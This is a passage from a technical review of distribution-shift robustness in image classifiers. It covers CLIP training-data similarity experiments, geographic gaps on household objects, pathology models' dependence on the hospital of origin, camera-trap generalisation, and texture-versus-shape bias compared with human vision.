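$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(a_1)} = \frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}.$$

As an invented example, suppose photographs and sketches are equally clear but their directions are 60 degrees apart. Training on photographs gives a ratio of 0.5, so a model with 84% accuracy on photographs gets 69% on sketches. Training on four times as many photographs raises these figures to 98% and 84%, a large improvement along the same line. A source whose direction is halfway between the two has a ratio of 1, so a model trained on it that scores 84% on photographs also scores 84% on sketches. Mixing that source equally with photographs dilutes it, which lowers the ratio to 0.73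 and gives 77% on sketches for a model that scores 84% on photographs.

In this model, robustness depends on how well the training data match both tests, and diversity alone doesn't improve it. Real networks are not linear and can learn several directions at once, so the result doesn't prove that diversity is useless. But together with the experiments, it counts against the view that any broader collection makes a model more robust. It also fits the uneven results that Taori and colleagues found among models trained on extra data.

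### Removing images that resemble the tests

The importance of the training mix suggests that CLIP may owe its scores to having trained on images like those in the tests. Drawings may have been common in its training data, as they may have been in the Instagram and JFT collections, and a web crawl could even include the test images themselves.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch images in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It classified about 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing very similar, and up to 69% when LAION contained a copy.

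To find out how much these images mattered, the researchers removed them and trained CLIP again. They started from a version of LAION with about half its images removed as duplicates, which had lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than a point. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing an existing CLIP model's embeddings of them. For each test image, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that photograph was. A sketch of a kettle in the test set therefore had no closer match in the remaining LAION images than in ImageNet. They also added ImageNet's training set, with artificial captions, to the training data.

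| Images removed from training | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Those close to ImageNet Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Those close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Those close to ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8% | 50.1% | 72.8% | 43.7% |
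| Those close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

Accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points, but the reduced model still scored about 30 points above the roughly 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches contribute to CLIP's performance but are not the main reason for it.

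LAION was no closer to ObjectNet's photographs than ImageNet was, so there were few images to remove, and removing them changed almost nothing. Near-copies therefore can't explain CLIP's results on objects in odd positions. But the similarity measure may respond more to the object and the style of the picture than to the viewpoint, so the experiment doesn't establish that unusual viewpoints were as rare in LAION as in ImageNet.

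### Removing every drawing

In the 2023 experiment, the researchers deleted sketches that resembled a test image from the training set but left millions of others. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats could stay. The researchers acknowledged this and left open whether CLIP could learn what sketches look like from sketches of cats and apply that to sketches of dogs.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove all renditions from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept fine surface texture. They used 13,000 of these to train classifiers that sort images by style, and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images placed in a category belonged there. After leaving out doubtful images, they had 57 million natural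 images and 16 million renditions. They also used the classifiers to check the reduced collection of 2023 and found that at least 6.4% of it, or about 12 million images, was still renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet.

The group then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each. It averaged the models' results over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, after removing test images of the wrong style.

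| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. Replacing some of the natural images with renditions recovered the lost accuracy, so leaving out the ambiguous pictures had not caused the drop. The natural-only model's accuracy on renditions, as a fraction of the accuracy of a model trained on ordinary LAION, was about the same at 4 million images as at 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that web-scale training makes models only appear to generalise to new styles, and that their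 results directly challenge the 2023 paper, which several of them had co-written.

The measurements themselves are compatible. The 2023 model could recognise a sketch without having seen a similar one, as long as it had seen millions of other sketches. The 2024 model had seen almost none and did much worse. CLIP can therefore recognise new pictures in a familiar style, but is much worse at recognising pictures in an unfamiliar one. It still has some ability with unfamiliar styles, and training on photographs helps. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

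The 2024 paper's critical conclusion applies to drawings but not to every natural shift. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain only photographs, the natural-only models had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION, so drawings in the training data don't explain CLIP's advantage on those tests. The advantage could come from the variety of viewpoints and settings in the training photographs. Testing this would require removing every photograph of an object taken from an odd angle, a category much harder to define than sketches.

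### A baseline that includes the training data

Another objection is that effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy as the baseline even for models that did not train on ImageNet.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues used 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 trained on YFCC to demonstrate the problem. When they predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly did better than predicted, so they looked more robust. When they predicted it from accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models mostly did better than predicted instead. In each case, the models trained on the other dataset scored low on the test used for the prediction, so their predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy was too low.

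Their remedy is to use both reference scores. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ its accuracy on the YFCC test set, they predict the shifted accuracy $\beta$ from

$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta) = w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b ,$$

where $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ come from a fit to all the models. The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is the height above it. The change can be large. On CIFAR-10.2, ImageNet-trained models were on average 3.9 points above a line based on CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, but only 0.6 points above the plane. Shi and colleagues report that the gains of CLIP-style models diminish in the same way.

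This is evidence against CLIP being generally resistant to distribution shift, though CLIP's actual scores stay the same. The method assumes that the reference sets are closer to each other than to the shifted set. That is plausible for photographs from Flickr and ImageNet, but less plausible when a reference set comes from LAION and the shifted set consists of sketches, because at least 8% of LAION's images are renditions.

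### Backgrounds that are rare on the web

In 2024, Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a stricter test of generalisation using combinations of animal and background that even a web crawl seldom contains. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a set of iNaturalist photographs of 45 kinds of animal. One part shows the animals in their usual surroundings and the other in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. The dataset exposed biases in CLIP-style models that tests on ImageNet had not revealed. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also classes it as a test of misleading backgrounds.

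Results on two other datasets give an idea of the size of the effect. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The wrong background thus multiplied the error rate by about two and a half for waterbirds and ten for landbirds. According to *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP did even worse at telling spiders from crabs. It correctly classified only about 42% of spiders on a beach, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the background evidently influenced it more than the animal did. That was the hardest group in the test and doesn't represent CLIP's usual accuracy.

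Model size seems to help with this fault. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP models of several sizes on pictures containing misleading cues for a class, and the larger models were better at telling these from true examples. CLIP also relied on misleading visual cues less than linear classifiers did, but it was much worse with ambiguous class names (a "crane" can be a bird or a machine) and text in the picture. A shared name doesn't affect a classifier trained on numbered labels, so learning from captions introduced some new faults.

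Training methods can also affect robustness. The 2022 paper's modified model, CLIPpy, was less sensitive to the Waterbirds backgrounds than OpenAI's CLIP, although it was trained on 12 million image-text pairs and CLIP on 400 million. Fang and colleagues ruled out only the methods that distinguish CLIP from an ordinary classifier as causes of its robustness, so other methods could still help.

Photographs of animals in unusual places may also differ from typical photographs in other ways, such as distance or lighting. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) introduces a more controlled test, using generated pictures of 33 kinds of object, each shown against the same set of backgrounds. The set therefore includes combinations that are probably rare in online photographs, such as a great white shark in a desert.

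### What scaling can fix if variety matters

In practice, the variety of training images is hard to separate from their quantity. Collecting 400 million captioned images for CLIP was a practical way to include sketches, cluttered rooms and odd viewpoints without listing them in advance. Once a collection has the right mix, more images and larger models raise accuracy along a trend line with higher accuracy on shifted test sets at the same ImageNet accuracy. ObjectNet scores have risen this way since CLIP, even though effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 has hardly changed.

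A smaller, well-chosen collection can also be enough. In the 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose the 100 million LAION images most similar to six standard test sets, and a CLIP model trained on them roughly matched one trained on twice as many. Because they used the tests to choose the images, the result is poor evidence about unfamiliar conditions, but it shows that the other images contributed little to the scores researchers usually use to judge robustness.

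These experiments also bear on the combinatorial argument of Yuille and Liu, who asked whether deep networks can learn to treat the factors of a scene separately. CLIP does so to some extent. It recognises sketches of objects when the closest sketches are missing from its training data, so it doesn't need an example of every combination of factors. But it does much worse when a whole style is missing, and it still makes mistakes when backgrounds are unusual. How far current networks separate the factors therefore depends on which values of each factor the training data include.

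The claim that scaling fixed brittleness is therefore most plausible for conditions that become well represented as a collection grows, such as household objects at odd angles. Images of sharks in deserts will remain rare in a larger web crawl, and the 2024 experiments give little reason to expect that more images of other kinds will make up for the shortage. In those experiments, training on 57 million natural images instead of 4 million left the relative disadvantage on drawings about the same.

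## Tests on data from homes, hospitals and wildlife cameras

Researchers designed ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and similar datasets to test classifiers, and CLIP-style models did better on them mainly because their training images were more varied. In everyday use, classifiers face unplanned changes, such as when they have to name soap in homes in both Nepal and Britain, find tumours on slides from a new hospital, or identify animals in front of a newly installed camera. Datasets from such settings usually record where each image came from, so researchers can see when a model with good average accuracy does badly for particular people or places. Many of these images didn't come from the web, so a larger web crawl won't necessarily contain anything like them.

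### Household objects across incomes and regions

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested five commercial image-recognition services and a ResNet-101 on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from 264 homes in 54 countries. The collection records each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. A system was counted as correct if any of its five best guesses matched the label. On average, accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than 50 dollars a month than for those with more than 3,500. It was about 15 points lower for objects from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for objects from the United States. For soap photographed in a Nepalese home, Microsoft's service guessed food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich.

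DeVries and colleagues traced the gap partly to training data. ImageNet and two similar collections contained few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and many such collections began from lists of English words. But they doubted that better sampling and more languages would be enough. They thought a full solution would probably need new training algorithms that could learn a class from few examples. This is close to the claim that scaling current methods will not help, and it can be tested on later models.

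*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models, including CLIP models trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. The test sets were Dollar Street and GeoDE, a crowd-sourced set of 40 kinds of household object from six regions. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on both. But each point gained on ImageNet went with a gain of about 1.5 points on ObjectNet and only 0.5 on Dollar Street, so the usual robustness tests exaggerate how much models have improved on objects from homes around the world.

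The gap between regions did not close either. On Dollar Street, the difference in accuracy between European and African homes was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. The gap averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE the corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, and a higher ImageNet score did not predict a smaller gap.

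The tripling sounds worse than it is, because a very weak model has little room for a gap. Suppose one model recognises 10% of objects from African homes and 15% from European ones, and a later model recognises 25% and 40%. The gap has tripled from 5 points to 15, although the later model is much better in both places. On the logit scale, the gap has grown only from 0.46 to 0.69. Accuracies on Dollar Street are low, so this may explain part of the reported widening. Even allowing for that, a decade of progress on ImageNet had not narrowed the gap on either dataset.

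Models with more parameters or more training images did not have smaller gaps. Their average gaps were, if anything, larger, though Richards and colleagues say the error bars are too wide to establish a trend. A modest amount of relevant data helped far more. The group took a vision transformer (a newer type of network) trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on part of Dollar Street.

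| | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street regional gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 65.4% | 4.9 points |
| After retraining | 76.8% | 5.5 points | 77.0% | 1.6 points |

Some of the rise on Dollar Street probably comes from learning its labels. The collection often labels objects by their use, so a straw mat can be a "bed", as *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) points out, and a pot for cooling things can be a "refrigerator". A person who saw only the photograph might not give those answers either. It is hard to say how much of the original gap was brittleness without human scores on the same images. The GeoDE result is more convincing because the retraining used no GeoDE photographs. The network's existing features were apparently good enough to remove about two-thirds of the gap once it had relevant examples, without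 the new algorithms that DeVries and colleagues expected.

### Tissue from another hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory stains and scans. Stains and scanners vary, so each hospital's images look slightly different. *WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as this one. In its Camelyon17 dataset, a network has to determine whether a small patch of lymph node contains tumour, a task where guessing gives 50%. A standard network was right 93.2% of the time on new patches from its training hospitals, but only 70.3% of the time on patches from elsewhere. Three training methods designed to cope with such shifts scored between 59.5% and 68.4% on those patches. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the order of the methods is uncertain, but none of them closed the gap.

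Developers have since trained much larger pathology models, some with billions of parameters, on up to millions of whole slides. These models learn from unlabelled images, and a hospital or company then fits a small classifier on top for each medical task. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined whether ten such models describe tissue by its biology or by its hospital. Each model turns a patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each of $n$ patches, the group found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. They counted how many of these neighbours shared the patch's cancer type ($b_i$ for patch $i$) and how many came from the same hospital or other centre ($h_i$). The robustness index is the ratio of the two totals,

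$$R = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n}{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n} .$$

If 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its hospital, the ratio is 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below its predecessor's 0.84. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy.

An embedding can encode which hospital a patch came from without doing harm, provided that the classifier ignores that information. To check for harm, de Jong and colleagues traced the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common class among its nearest neighbours. If the hospital made no difference, a fifth of the neighbours that led to a mistake would come from the patch's own hospital. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

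*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark, PathoROB, with tissue from 34 medical centres. All 20 models tested had robustness deficits. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop the benchmark, a classifier could identify the hospital from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue. Kömen and colleagues explain that large training sets don't automatically prevent this because training without labels teaches a network to capture any differences between images, including differences in staining and scanning.

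Scale helped to some extent. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of data models were trained on and their robustness on PathoROB. The models also differ in their training methods, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of data. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data were among the best on PathoROB. The number of parameters seems to matter less. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that twelve pathology models withstood realistic changes to images better than ResNets did, but that mid-sized models did as well as the largest or better.

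Training aimed directly at the problem brought a large further gain. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten existing models to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. On PathoROB's version of the index, where 1 is the best possible score, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2 went from 0.47 to 0.81. Phikon-v2 also improved on tissue from five hospitals that had contributed nothing to the fine-tuning, so it had not simply memorised the signatures of the hospitals that had. Average scores on 63 medical tasks rose slightly too. Most of the team work for Waiv, a company that has released two of the improved models, so an independent replication would be useful. If the result holds up, much of the models' dependence on the hospital comes from how developers train them, and developers can remove it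 without a new kind of network.

Most of this evidence concerns small patches of tissue. *HERO* (2026) notes that the field still lacks robustness tests that use whole slides from several institutions to predict how a disease will develop or respond to treatment. The size of the risk to patients is therefore uncertain.

### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Ecologists monitor animals with camera traps, which take a picture when they sense heat or movement. A fixed camera always photographs the same background. If most of the animals at one waterhole are zebras, a network can learn to label any picture of that waterhole "zebra". This works on new pictures from the same camera but fails on pictures from other cameras. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) credits Beery, Van Horn and Perona with showing that tests at locations used in training greatly overstate accuracy at new ones.

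The iWildCam dataset in *WILDS* measures this gap. It has 182 classes, one of which is "no animal". According to Miller and colleagues, the training images come from 243 cameras and the images for testing new sites come from 48 others. Scores are given in macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare species as much weight as common ones. A standard network scored 47.0 at known cameras and 31.0 at new ones, and the best of the three special training methods reached only 32.8 at new ones. The new-site test contains 42,791 images, but they come from just 48 places, so its scores are less precise than they would be with that many independent images. To account for this, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) resamples whole camera sites, where it can, when it calculates margins of error.

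Large pretrained models do help at camera locations that appear in the training set. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned CLIP models on a related dataset, and the largest reached 83.4% accuracy. With the same network design, pretraining on CLIP's data gave better results than pretraining on ImageNet. But they didn't test new locations, so their result doesn't show whether CLIP narrowed the accuracy gap between known and new locations.

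Field experience suggests that a gap remains. *Standing on Open Shoulders* describes an evaluation of camera-trap platforms on users' own pictures, which found that the platforms generally recognised only a low to moderate share of the animals of each species. Most users would still have to review the platforms' identifications. Openly released models such as DINOv2 and DINOv3 make it easier to adapt a classifier to one region's animals, but adapting classifiers by region is a different remedy from a single large model that works at every site.

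### ImageNet progress on practical tasks

In their main experiment, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better after training for a particular task. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes. For the networks above 70%, the table gives the slope of a line relating each task's score, on a scale from 0 to 100, to ImageNet accuracy.

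| Task | Points gained per point of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals at known camera sites | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.00 |

The satellite result means little, because most of the networks already scored above 99%. There was room for improvement on eye disease, but networks with better ImageNet scores didn't do better. After the team added training data, used larger images and distorted the training images more strongly, a ResNet-50 scored 0.896 out of a maximum of 1, and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. The winning contest entry, which combined several models and used other refinements, scored 0.936.

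Earlier work found that networks that did better on ImageNet also did consistently better on 12 other datasets, all drawn from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt conjecture that a large enough model with enough web data can do well on nearly any test drawn from the web, but that this may not work for images from elsewhere. Their CLIP results only partly fit this conjecture, because in the comparison with fixed network designs, CLIP's training data helped on three of the six tasks, including the protein images, which look nothing like ordinary photographs.

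These experiments are evidence against treating a higher ImageNet score as progress on vision in general. They don't measure brittleness directly, because every network trained on the task's own images before the test, so they don't show how much accuracy the same networks would lose at a new clinic or farm.

### Separating the causes

A model may score lower at a new site because the images there are harder, even if it copes well with change. In *WILDS*, for example, one task is to count heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Some regions grow wheat more densely, and dense wheat is harder to count wherever the model trained. To control for this, *WILDS* compares the original model with a second one, trained on a mixture that included images from the test regions. On the same test images, the original model scored 49.6% and the second scored 63.3%, so harder fields can't explain the 13.7-point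 difference.

The Camelyon17 and iWildCam figures lack this control, since they compare scores on different images. This matters less for iWildCam, because its hundreds of cameras were divided at random, so the known and new sites should be about equally difficult. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, so one unusual hospital could account for much of the drop.

Even a well-controlled comparison between sites doesn't show what about a new site lowers performance. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes sharp drops in performance in new regions to unfamiliar backgrounds and to species absent from the training pictures. Training on more backgrounds would not enable a network to name a species it has no label for.

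In the Camelyon pathology data, three of the five hospitals used the same model of scanner. Filiot and colleagues found that Phikon-v2 placed images from these three hospitals in a single cluster, while images from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters. This suggests that the clusters reflect the scanner more than patients or local procedures. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested such effects more directly, by deliberately varying the stain or the scanner for slides of soft-tissue tumours. Several large models proved fairly robust to these changes, particularly after training that included a few slides with varied staining.

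For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical pictures of the same class. They recorded differences in pose, size and style, and whether something hid the object. Researchers can then check which differences accompany models' errors on photographs from poorer homes, although a single photograph may differ in several ways at once.

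## Laboratory comparisons with human vision: texture and shape

Tests on household objects or tissue slides show how often a classifier fails, but rarely which features of a picture it was using. Psychologists who study vision separate such features by controlling every detail of a picture and letting people see it only briefly. Researchers at the University of Tübingen ran such experiments on people and neural networks, using the same pictures for both, to find out whether networks recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do, or by texture.

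### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures like the cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so the texture photographs for bottles showed many bottles crowded together. The team kept only source photographs that all four networks they tested classified correctly. They then used style transfer to combine the shape from one photograph with the texture from another. The pictures covered 16 everyday categories, including cats, elephants, trucks, clocks and bottles, and each pairing of a shape category with a texture category had five pictures. In 80 pictures the shape and texture came from the same category, so the analysis of bias used the other 1,200.

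Ten people viewed the pictures in a dark booth. Each picture appeared for less than a third of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. The noise limits the brain's feedback processing, which these networks lack. The viewer then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. In its instructions, the team did not mention shape or texture and told viewers that no answer was right or wrong. The team mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories.

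The score counts the answers that match the shape and those that match the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

People scored 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the four networks, was the closest to people, so progress on ImageNet had not led networks to use shape more. The much deeper ResNet-152 also relied mainly on texture, as did a network trained on Open Images, another large collection of labelled photographs. These results fit the weakest of the pessimistic claims, that more data of the same kind will not help.

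Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the texture bias came from the network or its training images. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000, so that surface patterns no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture had not changed, so the texture bias must have come largely from the training images.

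Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary photographs have this effect because a network can do well on them without learning whole shapes. They used a modified ResNet-50 that examines only squares of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot relate one square to another. It reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. When trained and tested on the repainted photographs, it reached only 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for a normal ResNet-50.

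Geirhos and colleagues also argued that relying on shape makes a network more robust to noise and other distortions. Their network trained only on repainted photographs did better than an ordinary one on almost all the distortions they tested themselves. But on ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 corruptions, its error score was 77.3, about the same as the ordinary network's 76.7 (lower is better). A network trained on both repainted and ordinary photographs scored 69.3. The variety of the training images may therefore have mattered more than the shape bias.

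### Answers that match neither cue

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. This matters because many of the blended pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise. Three hypothetical models, each tested on the 1,200 pictures, show the effect.

| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 600 | 300 | 33% |
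| B | 300 | 100 | 800 | 75% |
| C | 900 | 300 | 0 | 75% |

Model B recognises no more shapes than model A, but its shape-bias score is much higher because it is worse at recognising textures. Model C has the same score as B, although it recognises three times as many shapes. A rise in shape bias is therefore evidence of better shape recognition only if the number of shape answers also rises.

### Shape bias in larger models

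Some early gains came from changes in training, with no increase in scale. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that data augmentation affected texture bias more than network architecture did. For example, blurring some of the training images led networks to rely more on shape.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 models with people in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). Vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks. Among five ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training, shape bias rose with every increase in training, and the most strongly trained network came closer to people than nearly all the other models. But as their shape bias became more human-like, these networks also became more vulnerable to random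 distortions, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees lowered their accuracy by 50%.

The largest increase in scale came with ViT-22B, a Google vision transformer described in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). It has about 900 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and trained on about 4 billion images before fine-tuning on ImageNet. One version reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time. This is much closer to the human score than to ResNet-50's, though people chose the texture only about a third as often as the model did. The two models differ in architecture, size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these raised the score.

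In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) closed the remaining gap with models that generate images from text. To classify a picture, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise once for each class name, and chose the class whose name gave the best reconstruction. With this method, Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, slightly above the human score. Imagen has no built-in model of objects, so deep learning can reach the human level on this measure without one. But Imagen was trained to generate images rather than classify them, so its score can't be credited to scale alone.

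Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tracked texture bias through a single training run of an open version of CLIP, testing saved copies from its random starting state to the 65th pass through its data. The model developed a strong texture bias early, which fell as training continued. Its sensitivity to noise also peaked early and then declined. The model's size stayed the same, so longer training was enough to reduce the texture bias.

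The two declines may have different causes, because many properties of a network change steadily during training. The scoring also differed from the original experiment's. The team compared each picture with only two phrases, one naming the shape's class and one naming the texture's, so the model had to choose one or the other. A model that recognised nothing would score about 50%.

### Vision-language models and prompts

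*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), by Gavrikov and colleagues, tested many vision-language models by having them describe conflict pictures in words or choose from a list of categories. Within several families, models with larger language components had a shape bias a few per cent higher or lower than smaller ones, with no consistent direction. The largest models overall did not have the highest shape biases, and GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of 2023, had one of the lowest. Scaling a model's language component therefore doesn't reliably make its vision more human-like.

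The paper also lists each model's accuracy, which makes the shape scores easier to interpret. One version of InstructBLIP had a shape bias of 68.2% and an accuracy of 79.6%. If an answer counts as accurate when it matches either cue, about 54% of the model's answers matched the shape, 25% the texture and 20% neither.

Gavrikov and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt can shift a vision-language model's bias between shape and texture. Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so its image encoder must supply information about both cues. The shape score therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a low score doesn't mean the model can't detect the shape. According to the summary in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025), Gavrikov and colleagues also found that vision-language models built on transformer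 image encoders seem to have a higher shape bias than the encoders do alone.

### Removing one cue at a time

Choosing texture over shape when the two disagree is different from depending on texture when they agree. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, base their challenge to the original claim on this distinction. They also object to three details of the cue-conflict pictures and procedure:

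- The "texture" often included colour and pieces of shape, such as the outlines of the bottles in a crowd of bottles.
- Style transfer covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture far more of the picture than the shape.
- The icons that people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Geirhos and colleagues ran two control experiments that bear on these objections. In one, they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these pictures, as expected if the second objection is right. In the other, they told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture's category, but people still showed a substantial shape bias. This suggests that the human preference is strong. It doesn't answer the third objection, because the viewers used the same icons,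 but repeating the experiment with written category names would.

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts between cues altogether. They chose 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

1. They cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the overall outline.
2. They did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as a wheel or an ear.
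3. They applied a filter that smooths fine texture but preserves edges.
4. They removed the colour.

Twenty people each saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds and either chose from a list of category names or pressed a separate button if they couldn't make out the picture. The table gives accuracy on each altered version as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
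|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, but only a fifth after the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict experiment wrongly indicated a dependence on texture. A modern training recipe more than doubled the same architecture's score on the finer shuffle. Overall, CLIP's results were closest to people's.

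The table also supports a weaker form of the original claim. When the texture was smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 lost 20.5% of its accuracy, about ten times the human loss of 2.1%. With the finer shuffle, the network lost about three times as much as people did. The network therefore depended more than people on every cue, and the difference was larger for texture than for either kind of shape.

The filters also differ in strength, which weakens comparisons between cues within one network. In a check by Burgert and colleagues, smoothing with nearly the same settings left about half of the measured texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the measured shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would probably lose more from the shuffle. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares, which could cause errors unrelated to the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues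 acknowledge both the incomplete suppression and the artefacts.

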